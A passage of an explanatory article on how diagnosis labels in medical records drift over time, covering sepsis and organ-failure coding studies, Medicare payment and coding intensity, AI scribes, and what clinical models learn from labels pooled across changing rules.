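| Fixed clinical criteria | +0.6% | −2.3% to +3.5% |
| Explicit codes | +10.3% | +7.2% to +13.3% |
| Explicit codes or combinations | +7.3% | +5.0% to +9.5% |

The intervals for the codes don't overlap with the interval for the clinical criteria, so having more septic patients can explain only a small part of the rise in codes. Among patients who met the clinical criteria, the share with an explicit code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%.

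Clinical criteria can drift as well. The researchers excluded high blood lactate, a common sign of sepsis, from their trend analysis because doctors were ordering lactate tests more often every year. Their method treated a missing result as normal, so more testing would have increased the number of sepsis cases they counted. When they included lactate, sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year.

In-hospital mortality showed a similar pattern, falling by 7.0% a year among patients with explicit codes but by only 3.3% among those who met the clinical criteria. Hospitals were also sending more septic patients to hospice, where their deaths no longer counted as hospital deaths. As a result, "died in the hospital" was still an accurate label but a poorer proxy for dying of the illness. The combined rate of death or discharge to hospice did not change significantly among patients who met the clinical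 criteria.

### Better recognition or a lower threshold

If sepsis itself was not becoming much more common, doctors may have become better at recognizing it, as sepsis campaigns in these years urged them to. Rhee and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues both favor this kind of explanation. Or doctors and coders may have begun to apply the diagnosis to milder or more doubtful cases. Klompas and Rhee liken the problem to measuring "a moving and uncertain target with a moving and uncertain measuring stick".

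Better recognition is still a label-meaning shift, because the same patient would get a label in 2014 but not in 2009. But the difference between the two explanations matters for training a model. If recognition improved, a_t rose and the newer labels are more accurate than the older ones. If the threshold fell, b_t, the chance of a label without the original condition, also rose, and the newer labels cover more than the original condition.

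The St. Louis data are reasonably consistent with better recognition of sepsis. Deaths among patients coded for sepsis rose by 8.8% a year while the hospital's overall death rate stayed flat, which suggests that coders were assigning sepsis codes to deaths they would once have recorded under other diagnoses. An influx of mild cases should have lowered the proportion of coded patients who died. That proportion did not change significantly, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out such an influx, with an interval from a 7.5% annual fall to a 7.0% annual rise.

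The national data are consistent with both explanations. A 10.3% annual increase in explicit codes compounds to about 63% over five years. Among patients who met the clinical criteria, the coded share rose from 24.9% to 30.5% and the number of patients rose slightly, so the number with an explicit code can have grown by only about 26%. By this rough calculation, explicit codes grew fastest among patients who did not meet the criteria. Some of these patients surely had sepsis, since the criteria missed about 30% of the cases that physicians found on review. Others may have received the code because of a lower threshold. The record review measured the codes' accuracy overall, not for each year, so it can't distinguish the two groups.

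The implicit method depends on organ failure codes, and the best evidence for a lower threshold comes from an earlier study of those codes. In *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, Rhee, Murphy and colleagues (2015) examined 191,695 hospitalizations with suspected infection at two Boston hospitals from 2005 to 2013. They compared the code for acute kidney failure with a fixed laboratory criterion of creatinine at least 2.0 mg/dL and at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline. The counts in the second and third rows below are calculated from their published percentages.

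| Hospitalizations with suspected infection | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Met the laboratory criterion | 3,144 | 2,338 |
| Met the criterion and had the code | about 1,860 (59.3%) | about 2,050 (87.5%) |
| Had the code without meeting the criterion | about 990 | about 2,880 |
| Average rise in creatinine among coded patients | 1.99 mg/dL | 1.49 mg/dL |

Better recognition can explain why coders missed far fewer of the clear cases (second row). It does not explain why the number of coded patients who fell short of the criterion nearly tripled, or why the typical coded patient had a smaller rise in creatinine. The share of coded patients who met the criterion fell from 65.2% to 41.5%. Clear cases had become rarer, which would lower that share, but not by this much. If coders had kept labeling about 990 patients a year who fell short of the criterion and catching 59.3% of the clear cases,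 the share would have fallen to about 58%. If they had labeled the same 990 but caught 87.5% of the clear cases, as they actually did, it would have been about 67%.

These added codes may have been correct. The researchers had deliberately chosen a strict criterion, and kidney specialists had loosened their definition of kidney injury. The older RIFLE definition required creatinine to rise to 1.5 times its starting level for the mildest stage, while a definition published in 2007 required a rise of only 0.3 mg/dL. A patient whose creatinine rose from 1.0 to 1.4 mg/dL would have qualified only under the new definition, but the ICD-9-CM code remained 584 under both.

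Coding for respiratory failure and acidosis also became more complete as the share of clear cases fell. Coding for shock became more complete without a significant fall in that share, so the threshold did not drop for every diagnosis. Low platelet count was the only condition whose coding did not become more complete, and it was also absent from Medicare's list of major complications, which strongly affect hospital payments.

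The drift also changed how sick the septic patients appeared. Among patients with the explicit code for severe sepsis, the average number of failing organs rose from 1.78 to 2.21 when the researchers identified organ failure from codes, but fell from 2.87 to 2.53 when they used laboratory results and treatments. A researcher with only the claims data would have concluded that these patients were getting sicker. Drift affects the implicit method too. From 2005 to 2013, hospitalizations with codes for both infection and organ failure rose by 72%, while hospitalizations with an infection code and clinical signs of organ failure rose by 20%.

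The study covers only two academic hospitals, and its direct evidence of a lower threshold concerns organ failure rather than sepsis. But it shows that better recognition does not fully explain the growth in codes.

### When a hospital sets out to change the record

Some hospitals change their documentation on purpose. In *Impact of documentation on interpretation of administrative data*, a reply to the Boston study, Antonios (2016) points out that hospitals across the United States had set up programs to improve what doctors write, mainly for financial reasons. Hospitals often compare their actual deaths with the number a statistical model predicts from their patients' recorded conditions. In the programs Antonios cites, fuller documentation raised the predicted number while the actual number stayed the same, so the hospitals' results looked better.

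Lausanne University Hospital introduced a sepsis program in stages from November 2021. It trained staff and gave them a standard set of tests to order and a form for suspected cases. To monitor its care, the hospital also used an AI algorithm to classify patients after discharge, based on their measurements and treatments. Despraz, Matusiak and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*, report that among hospital stays that included time in a program ward, the share with a sepsis code rose from 2.62% in 2020 to 4.48% in 2024. The share the algorithm flagged as sepsis was almost unchanged, going from 9.23% to 9.24%. Coding in the comparison wards did not change significantly.

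The program probably caused much of the increase in coding, given the timing and the comparison wards. But the comparison wards treated different illnesses, and the algorithm is an imperfect measure. It was trained on cases that the program's own experts had classified, and it identified only 27% of the confirmed cases in one small test set. Among patients who stayed entirely within program wards, flagged sepsis also rose, from 4.28% to 5.16%, though coded sepsis more than doubled. Deaths among flagged patients fell, so the program may have changed care as well as coding.

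Coding does not always drift upward. In Hong Kong, sepsis defined from clinical records rose by 2.8% a year from 2009 to 2018, while explicitly coded sepsis fell by 4.0% a year, according to *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*. A correction based on American trends would therefore make the Hong Kong figures less accurate. In Germany, *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* found no substantial change in coding accuracy between 2015 and 2017, even though Sepsis-3 appeared midway through that period.

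### A broken input and a moved label

None of these studies trained a model on the changing codes. *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022), a joint project of MIT and the news outlet STAT, did test how sepsis models perform over time. It used MIMIC-IV records of about 50,000 intensive care patients from 2008 to 2019. The companies Epic and Dascena sell sepsis prediction software but do not publish their models, so the researchers built imitations from the inputs each company is known to use. They trained these to predict the onset of sepsis six hours ahead, using patients from 2008 to 2010, and tested them on later patients.

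They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

| Neural network with Epic's inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
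|---|---|---|---|---|
| With diagnosis codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |

The first network ended up little better than guessing. Some of its inputs were chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, taken from ICD codes. Its training data contained only ICD-9 codes, so it could not use the ICD-10 codes that replaced them in October 2015. When the researchers trained a new network without these inputs, the decline shrank from 0.204 to 0.045. With all the years mixed together for training and testing, including the codes raised the network's score only from 0.783 to 0.787.

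The switch broke an input to the network. The sepsis label in the experiment did not come from ICD codes, so it was unaffected, but the network lost information about the patients. Logistic regression, a simpler model, lost about 0.08 with or without the codes, so something else must have caused its decline.

The researchers also found a change in the label. They followed Sepsis-3, which requires both worsening organ function and a suspected infection. Records don't directly measure a doctor's suspicion, so the researchers inferred it from orders for antibiotics and a microbiology sample. A patient with failing organs whose doctor ordered antibiotics but no sample would not count as septic. The timing of the sample matters too, because organ failure counts only if it occurs between 48 hours before the suspicion and 24 hours after it.

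Over the years, staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of intensive care, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from about 9 hours after admission to about 12. Screening tests for MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, fell by 86%, while blood cultures fell by 16%. If a routine screening swab counts as a sign of suspected infection, dropping the swab can change the label without any change in what doctors suspect. The patients may have changed too, since clinicians told the researchers that the hospital's acquisitions and partnerships had altered its patient mix. The data don't show how much of the three-hour delay came from sepsis actually starting later.

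When onset is recorded later, the model's input changes as well as the label. The model received data only up to six hours before onset, so it had about three hours of intensive care data for a patient with onset at hour 9 and six hours for one with onset at hour 12. The extra data could make prediction easier, while the change in which patients count as septic could make it harder. Yang and colleagues did not measure the net effect. The network without diagnosis codes got worse during the period when recorded onset moved later, but that doesn't show the delay was the cause.

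Developers could repair the input by translating the new codes or leaving them out. To repair the label, someone would have to decide what should count as onset when staff take fewer samples, and then determine onset again for every patient.

### Two children's hospitals

Documentation habits also differ between hospitals during the same period. In *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024) compared 59,298 admissions to the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto with 24,639 children's admissions at Stanford Medicine from 2018 to 2022. The children were similar in age and sex. The researchers chose seven conditions that a laboratory test can define, such as anemia, and gave each admission one label based on diagnosis codes and others based on test results.

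Stanford assigned diagnosis codes more often for all seven conditions. The odds of a label are the number of admissions with it divided by the number without it. After adjustment for age and repeat admissions, the odds of a diagnosis code at Stanford were 2.2 times as high for neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells, and 18.4 times as high for hyperkalemia, an excess of potassium in the blood. For labels based on test results, the odds ratios ranged only from about 0.7 to 2.9.

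| Hyperkalemia | Toronto | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium above the hospital's own normal range | 9.2% of admissions | 6.5% |
| Severe, by a threshold common to both | 1.4% (810 admissions) | 2.4% (588) |
| Diagnosis code | 0.1% (38 admissions) | 1.4% (353) |

Even if all 38 Toronto codes belonged to severe cases, more than 95% of the severe cases there had no code. The Toronto codes were also a poor guide to which wards the affected children were in. The correlation between a ward's number of abnormal results for a condition and its number of codes for that condition ranged from 0.01 to 0.36, compared with 0.51 to 0.87 at Stanford.

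Guo and colleagues suggest that coding practices in the two countries contributed, and note that differences in record software and data processing may have too. They did not train a model on either set of labels, but a developer who pooled the two hospitals' codes would give a model very different labels for children with the same potassium level.

Labels based on test results would remove most, but not all, of this disagreement. Toronto ran fewer tests per day, and an untested child can't have an abnormal result. The two hospitals also used different normal ranges for some tests, so the same platelet count could be normal in Toronto and abnormal at Stanford.

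## Payment rules that change what gets coded

Payment may be one reason coding became more complete in the Boston study of organ failure codes. Medicare has two main payment systems that depend on recorded diagnoses, one for hospital stays and one for private insurers. In both, officials have had to estimate how much of a rise in recorded illness came from the payment rule.

### What one diagnosis is worth to a hospital

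Medicare pays a hospital a fixed sum for most inpatient stays. After discharge, a coder assigns a principal diagnosis, which is the main reason for the stay, and secondary diagnoses for the patient's other conditions. Software uses these codes to put the stay in a diagnosis-related group. Each group has a weight, and the payment is roughly the hospital's base rate multiplied by that weight.

In October 2007, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began replacing 538 groups with 745 that distinguish severity more finely, according to the American Hospital Association. The table shows the effect on payment for a patient admitted with bleeding in the gut who may also have heart failure. It assumes a base rate of $5,000 and uses the fully phased-in weights.

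| What the chart records about the heart | Old groups | New groups |
|---|---|---|
| No heart failure | $2,904 | $3,789 |
| "Congestive heart failure" and nothing more | $5,148 | $3,789 |
| Chronic systolic heart failure | $5,148 | $5,019 |
| Acute systolic heart failure | $5,148 | $8,186 |

Any mention of heart failure brought the same payment under the old payment groups. Under the new ones, a nonspecific mention added nothing, while "acute systolic" heart failure added about $4,400. Hospitals therefore had a reason to ask doctors for more precise wording, even if their patients were no sicker than before.

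CMS expected this and planned to cut payments by 1.2% in the first year and 1.8% in each of the next two. Hospitals argued that CMS had overestimated the effect. Congress lowered the first two cuts to 0.6% and 0.9% but also required a later correction if actual claims showed a larger effect (CMS, 2009). The cuts applied whether or not a hospital changed its practices, and the trade publication HealthLeaders told hospitals they could offset the combined 1.5% with strong clinical documentation.

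To make its estimate, CMS sorted the claims from fiscal year 2008 into both the new groups and the old ones. Each time it calculated the case-mix index, which CMS's *Files for FY 2009 Final Rule and Correction Notice* defines as the average weight per discharge. The index was 2.8% higher with the new groups. Some of that gap could have come from the new weights, so CMS repeated the comparison with the 2007 claims, which hospitals had coded before the change. The gap for those claims was only 0.3%. Dividing 1.028 by 1.003 gives 1.025, so CMS attributed a 2.5% increase to documentation and coding.

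A general increase in illness would raise both indexes and largely cancel out. But the old groups were less sensitive to severity, so if more of the bleeding patients really had acute heart failure, the new index would rise more than the old one, and the method would attribute some of that increase to changes in coding.

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, judged CMS's methods valid and confirmed its findings with claims from 2007 to 2009. By 2009, coding changes were causing overpayments equal to 3.9% of annual inpatient payments. Adding the 1.5% that CMS had already cut gives a total effect of about 5.4% in two years.

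### What one diagnosis is worth to an insurer

More than half of eligible Medicare beneficiaries now get coverage from a private insurer through Medicare Advantage. Medicare pays the insurer for each member according to a risk score, which predicts that member's costs. A doctor records a diagnosis, the insurer submits the code, and a CMS model assigns it to a condition category. Each category in the model adds a set amount to the next year's payment.

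MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) gives the example of an 80-year-old man under the 2022 rates. Medicare paid his insurer $6,726 for his age and sex and $1,284 for his uncomplicated diabetes, for a total of $8,010. If the insurer also documented vascular disease, the payment rose by $3,620 to $11,630. In traditional Medicare, which pays doctors directly, most payments for office visits depend on the service rather than the diagnosis, so a doctor has little financial reason to list every chronic condition.

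Insurers review medical charts and arrange health risk assessments, some in members' homes, to find diagnoses that doctors haven't reported. MedPAC found 9.0 million condition categories in 2022 that came only from a chart review and 5.7 million only from a health risk assessment. Together these sources brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023.

Some insurers appear to choose charts for review that are likely to yield more revenue, sometimes with the help of AI. Several lawsuits allege that insurers used these reviews to add codes without checking the ones they had already submitted. If so, the reviews would add missing diagnoses but leave false ones in place, and the resulting labels would err toward diagnoses that patients don't have.

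Practice ownership also affects what gets coded. MedPAC describes a working paper that followed patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care practices. The patients' risk scores were 25% higher after two years and 35% higher after five. A sudden decline in their health is an unlikely explanation, because they did not use more care and risk scores based on their prescriptions did not rise.

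### Comparing insurers with traditional Medicare

MedPAC uses the term "coding intensity" for the extra risk score that comes from recording more diagnoses for private plan members than traditional Medicare would record for the same people. Their average scores can also differ because the two populations differ, so MedPAC compares two ratios, set out in MedPAC (2023):

coding intensity = (D_private / D_traditional) ÷ (G_private / G_traditional) − 1

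D is the average risk score with diagnoses included, and G is the average score from demographics alone. If private plan members were younger, their G might be 5% below traditional Medicare's. If their D were still 4.5% above traditional Medicare's, coding intensity would be 1.045/0.95 − 1, or 10%.

The current version of the method accounts for age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and whether a person lives in an institution. It assumes that groups alike in these respects are equally ill on average. As MedPAC (2026) acknowledges, it therefore attributes any remaining difference to coding rather than to worse health.

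MedPAC estimates that coding intensity was 17% in 2023 and 14% in 2024, and projects 12% for 2025 and 10% for 2026. CMS cuts private plans' risk scores by 5.9%, the legal minimum, which leaves them about 4% too high in 2026 (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04). MedPAC puts the cost at $22 billion. In 2024, coding intensity at the ten largest insurers ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it.

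Laboratory results can help check for coding differences without assuming that people in private plans and traditional Medicare are equally healthy. MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues that used laboratory data and medical records. After adjustment for age and sex, it found that chronic kidney disease and obesity were no more common in private plans. In another study, Kronick and colleagues found that stage 3 kidney disease appeared 56% more often in insurers' data than in traditional Medicare's, and obesity 96% more often. The studies used different samples, so the gap between their results is not an exact measure of excess coding. Diabetes was actually more common in private plans, so not every difference should be attributed to coding.

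Training a kidney disease model on both sets of claims would probably give it different labels for patients with the same kidney function. If insurance type were an input, the model could learn that private coverage predicts kidney disease. This is an inference from the codes, since neither study trained a clinical model on them.

### The insurers' objections

MedPAC's March 2025 report put coding intensity for 2025 at 16%, or 10% after the cut required by law. AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, replied that CMS had "effectively rebutted" such estimates by keeping the cut at its legal minimum. CMS's decision is weak evidence against the estimates, because it has never exceeded the minimum, even in years when several independent methods found much higher coding intensity. For 2021, for example, two studies cited by MedPAC put coding intensity at 17.4% and 18.6%.

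Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for the insurer-backed Better Medicare Alliance, makes a better argument. It cites an analysis by CMS leaders that found an effect of only 1.5% to 2%, compared with MedPAC's earlier 10%. But that analysis assumed the new payment model, V28, was fully in force, while MedPAC's 10% was for a year when V28 determined only two-thirds of the score. The closest comparison is with MedPAC's 4% for 2026, because both figures account for the legal cut and all of V28.

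Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, point out that the CMS analysis applied V28 to 2022 records and assumed insurers would not change their coding in response. The analysis therefore probably overstates how much V28 will reduce coding intensity.

Buck's warning that MedPAC's figures are estimates is better supported. MedPAC has since lowered its projection for 2025 from 16.4% to 12.5%. About half of the revision came from the first actual V28 scores and nearly all the rest from slower recent growth in coding intensity. An error of that size matters when billions of dollars depend on the figure, but the revised estimate still shows a substantial coding difference.

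### V28 changed the prices

CMS phased in its new payment model, V28, from 2024 to 2026. Under V28, CMS stopped paying for about 2,000 diagnosis codes that were especially easy to document strategically. One was angina, chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart, which the private plans that coded most intensively had reported 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. CMS also now pays the same for diabetes with and without complications, because insurers had been reporting complications far more often.

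MedPAC calculated that coding intensity for 2024 was about 18% under the old model and 9% under V28. V28 made the largest difference for the insurers that had coded most intensively, so it seems to have worked as intended.

The two figures are based on records from the same year. V28 halved the measured coding intensity by changing which diagnoses counted and how much they paid, without removing any diagnoses from anyone's record. The fall from 17% to a projected 10% is therefore not a sign that the labels are becoming more accurate. Under the old model's prices, coding intensity rose by 0.7 percentage points from 2023 to 2024.

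The labels may change later, as insurers respond to the new prices. Insurers now have less reason to search for angina, so recorded angina could fall even if members' hearts are no healthier. They also have more reason to look for conditions they are still paid for. After an earlier revision removed some diagnoses, MedPAC saw coding intensity grow faster than usual between 2014 and 2015. Similarly, Brookings (2026) raises the possibility that if CMS stops paying for diagnoses from chart reviews that are not linked to a recorded visit, insurers may report them in other ways.

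### Thoroughness, thresholds and fraud

A health plan may report more stage 3 kidney disease this year than last because its coders found patients whose tests had shown poor kidney function for years but whose doctors had never reported the disease. Such thorough coding is legal and, like better recognition of sepsis, makes the labels more accurate.

Or doctors may have started giving the diagnosis to patients with borderline results. This lowers the threshold for the diagnosis, so a model trained on the new labels learns a broader condition. Reasonable doctors may disagree about whether these patients have the disease.

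The plan commits fraud if it knowingly submits the code for patients whose records don't support it. A model trained on such codes learns from unsupported diagnoses. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, from the data company Trilliant Health, notes that Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to resolve federal allegations of fraudulent coding.

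CMS audits samples of members' charts to check whether they support the submitted diagnoses. These audits can find unsupported codes, but thorough coding and many borderline diagnoses will pass, even though both change what the label means over time. Audits can also find errors that do not add to coding intensity. As MedPAC notes, this is the case if private plans and traditional Medicare submit unsupported diagnoses equally often.

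### AI note-taking tools

AI scribes listen to a medical visit and draft the doctor's note, and some also suggest billing codes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) report in *Policy brief* that Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14% more diagnoses relevant to risk scores per visit after adopting a scribe. The scribe's vendor published that figure. At Texas Oncology, documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit.

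Dai and colleagues caution that such increases are not necessarily inflation, because busy doctors often omit long-standing conditions. A scribe that notes a patient's mention of her old kidney problem could make the record more accurate, but it could also turn passing remarks into diagnoses. Either explanation could account for a 14% rise or an extra diagnosis per visit, so distinguishing them requires independent evidence about the patients, such as the laboratory criterion in the Boston study.

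Other evidence comes from the level at which doctors bill a visit, which depends on its complexity or length. Trilliant Health examined six health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at high levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. Trilliant Health favors fuller documentation as the explanation, but the rules for choosing a visit level changed in 2021, and without a comparison group the analysis can't separate the effect of the scribes from that of the new rules.

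Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used a comparison group. They followed 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe, from January 2023 to April 2025. Adoption was associated with 5.8% more billing units and 2.8% more visits, which works out to about 3% more units per visit. Insurers did not deny more claims. This is better evidence of an effect on billing, but it doesn't show whether patients' diagnoses changed.

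In *AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, reports a sharp increase in maternity patients coded with anemia from acute blood loss, many of whom never received treatments such as transfusions. Its companion report, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, estimates that more intensive coding of maternity admissions added $22 million in costs. The association links the more intensive coding to AI because the timing matches hospitals' adoption of AI tools, but it didn't compare hospitals that used the tools with those that didn't.

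The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims "unsubstantiated" and says they ignore an aging patient population, among other causes. Aging is a poor explanation for a sharp rise among women giving birth. But the missing transfusions don't prove the diagnoses wrong, since a patient can be anemic without needing one. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that documentation specialists often find this diagnosis when they review obstetric charts, particularly after cesarean sections, so hospitals that began reviewing these charts could have produced the same increase without AI. Blood counts before and after delivery would be much more informative than the bills.

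In at least one setting, fuller notes did not come with more diagnosis and treatment. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* compared notes from 20,302 annual checkups, 5,076 of them written with an AI scribe. The AI-scribed notes contained more psychiatric symptoms, but 14% of those visits had a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a referral, compared with 17% of the others, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment*. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that every scribe raises every kind of code. Depression codes may also respond differently from codes that a billing tool suggests.

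### When the model pays for its own labels

The Medicare Advantage payment model is a predictive model that CMS fits to the diagnoses and costs of people in traditional Medicare, then applies to private plan members. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* describes the payment model's core assumption that the same recorded conditions mean the same underlying health in both groups.

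An invented example shows how this can fail even when every code is true. Of 1,000 people in traditional Medicare, 100 have an illness that costs $3,000 a year to treat, but doctors record it for only 50. The other 50 raise the average cost of the 950 people without the code by about $158. The fitted model therefore adds $158 for everyone and another $2,842 for each person with the code. These payments total $300,000, which equals the cost of treating all 100 people.

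A private insurer with 1,000 identical members finds and records all 100 cases. Under the model, it now receives 1,000 × $158 + 100 × $2,842, or about $442,000, for the same $300,000 of care. The insurer's more accurate labels make the payment less accurate, because the model's prices were estimated from the records of doctors who recorded only half of the cases.

Suppose CMS then refits the model to the private insurers' own records. If the insurers record exactly the 100 real cases, the model will learn the correct price of $3,000. But if they have also begun to code 100 borderline patients who need no extra care, it will learn a price of $1,500. An insurer that keeps to the stricter standard will then receive $150,000 for $300,000 of care, and will have to code borderline patients too or lose money. Each refit can make the looser threshold harder to abandon. AI developers face a related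 problem when they use user approval as both a measure of quality and a reward.

The hospital system already works much like this, because CMS regularly recalculates the weights of the diagnosis groups from hospitals' claims. If hospitals start to record acute heart failure in milder cases, the average cost of that group falls, and its weight will then fall too.

In Medicare Advantage, fitting the model to traditional Medicare partly interrupts the loop because private insurers' codes don't directly set the prices. Those codes still influence which categories CMS removes, as angina showed. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments*, CMS proposed refitting the model with more recent data for 2027 but postponed the change to give insurers time to adjust to V28. Policymakers have also questioned whether a model based on traditional Medicare suits private plans.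 *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data* examines using the plans' own data instead. That would remove the mismatch in the invented example, but it would also let insurers' coding habits directly set their future prices. The law requires CMS to cut the plans' scores by at least 5.9% only until it makes that switch.

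## What a model learns from labels of mixed meaning

Developers usually train a clinical model on several years of records, because one year seldom contains enough cases of a rare condition. If the labelling rule changed during those years, the training set contains labels made under both rules but with the same name. What the model learns from them depends on how training scores its predictions.

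Suppose a fraction f of the training cases with inputs x have the label "yes", and the model gives each of them the probability q. Under the most common scoring method, called cross-entropy, the average penalty per case is

−f · ln(q) − (1 − f) · ln(1 − q)

The penalty is smallest where its slope is zero, which means f/q = (1 − f)/(1 − q), and therefore q = f. The model does best by predicting the fraction of "yes" labels among its training cases. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) uses the general form of this result, in which the true conditional probability is the only prediction that minimizes cross-entropy. But that probability is true only of the labels in the pool. If they come from several periods, it is an average:

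f(x) = Σ_t w_t(x) · P(Y=1 | x, S_t)

Here w_t(x) is the share of the training cases with inputs x that come from period t.

Take a borderline chart that coders label positive 20% of the time under the old rule and 60% of the time under the new one. If 70% of such charts in the pool are old, the model learns

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32

This prediction is too high for the old rule and too low for the new one. If the hospital flags patients at a probability of 0.5 or more, it will not flag this chart's patient, although today's coders would label the chart positive more often than not. The prediction reaches 0.5 only when new charts make up three-quarters of the pool. A hospital with seven years of old charts and a steady number of patients would need 21 years of new charts to reach that share.

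The weights apply to each kind of input separately. If a screening program has recently brought in many borderline patients, only 40% of the borderline charts may be old even though 70% of all charts are. The model then learns 0.44 for the borderline charts.

Training data rarely contain the same input twice, so a real model's predictions also depend on the labels of similar inputs and will not match these averages exactly. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that a model's probabilities will still roughly match the labels if no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce the penalty much. They consider this condition plausible for well-trained deep networks.

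### Testing on the same mixture

Developers commonly set aside a random part of their data to test the finished model. The table follows 1,000 borderline charts from the example.

| | Old rule | New rule | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline charts | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Labeled positive | 140 (20%) | 180 (60%) | 320 (32%) |
| Model's prediction | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Labels that agree with not flagging the chart | 80% | 40% | 68% |

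On average, a random fifth of these charts will contain 140 old charts, 28 of them labeled positive, and 60 new charts, 36 of them labeled positive. That makes 64 positives among 200 charts, or 32%, which is what the model predicts. The developer will conclude that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the label occurs. A larger test set would only confirm the 32% more precisely.

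After deployment, coders apply the new rule to every new patient. They will label 60% of the borderline charts positive, but the model will still predict 32%.

### When the inputs reveal the period

So far the model's inputs have not distinguished old charts from new ones. Suppose the hospital introduced a new note template on the day the rule changed. For charts with the old template, w_t(x) is now 1 for the old period and 0 for the new one, and these values are swapped for charts with the new template. The model can learn both rules, predicting 20% for the old template and 60% for the new one.

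Training pushes the model toward this solution because it lowers the average penalty on the borderline charts from 0.627 to 0.552. It also looks better on a random test split, where the share of correct yes-or-no answers rises from 68% to 74%.

The model will even be right about current patients as long as the template and the rule go together. But the template has no bearing on anyone's illness, and a clinic may keep the old template while its coders follow the new rule. The model will then predict 20% for charts that the coders label positive 60% of the time. A model that couldn't tell the periods apart would predict 32%, which is a smaller error.

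Many inputs could reveal the period a record comes from. An ICD-10 code in an American patient's history shows that the record dates from October 2015 or later. Images can contain such cues too. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks on hip X-rays to identify the scanner model, which they did almost perfectly, and to estimate the year of the scan, where they accounted for 39% of the variation. The fracture detector had an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test images, but only 0.52, about the same as guessing, when patients with and without fractures had similar backgrounds, scanners and other circumstances of care. Networks don't always depend on such cues. A different group's fracture detector kept an AUC of 0.99 in a similar test, though that test had fewer variables to balance.

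The closest real example of switching between labeling rules involves two hospitals rather than two periods. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. At the NIH, software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports using hand-written language rules. For Mount Sinai, the researchers trained a separate program on 405 reports they had labeled by hand. In the resulting data, 1.2% of the NIH images and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled positive for pneumonia.

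| Test of the model trained on both hospitals | AUC for pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Images from both hospitals, pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai images only | 0.805 |
| NIH images only | 0.733 |
| Images from a third source, in Indiana | 0.815 |

Ranking cases by hospital alone, without the images, scored 0.861 on the pooled test. Another network could recognize the hospital from the X-ray in more than 99.9% of cases, so the pneumonia model could have used this shortcut. To test whether a model would do so, the researchers selected images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or much more common at one. When it was ten times as common at one hospital, the pooled score rose, but performance in Indiana did not.

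Mount Sinai's patients were older on average, and probably sicker, so the different labelling methods may explain only part of the gap in pneumonia rates. The experiment shows that a network can exploit a difference between sources, whatever caused it, but not how often models do this when a labelling rule changes over time.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten large models that developers build on to analyze tissue images. The models' internal representations revealed which medical center had prepared a sample more reliably than they revealed the type of cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarizes a later study of 20 such models, which found that none was fully robust to differences between centers.

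### How researchers split their data

A developer could at least partly expose both problems by testing on only the most recent records. In the example, the test would show that the model predicts 32% when the observed rate is 60%. The test would not catch a model that switches its predictions according to the template until some clinic's template no longer matched its rule.

Few researchers in the field have tested their models this way. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, reviewed papers from the Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning, which specializes in machine learning for health, and from the journal *Radiology*.

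| Papers reviewed | Trained or evaluated a model | Split the data by time | Ignored time | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIL 2022, all papers | 23 | 0 | 21 | 2 |
| CHIL 2021, first 20 papers | 20 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| *Radiology*, first 20 search results for 2022–2023 | 14 | 0 | 13 | 1 |

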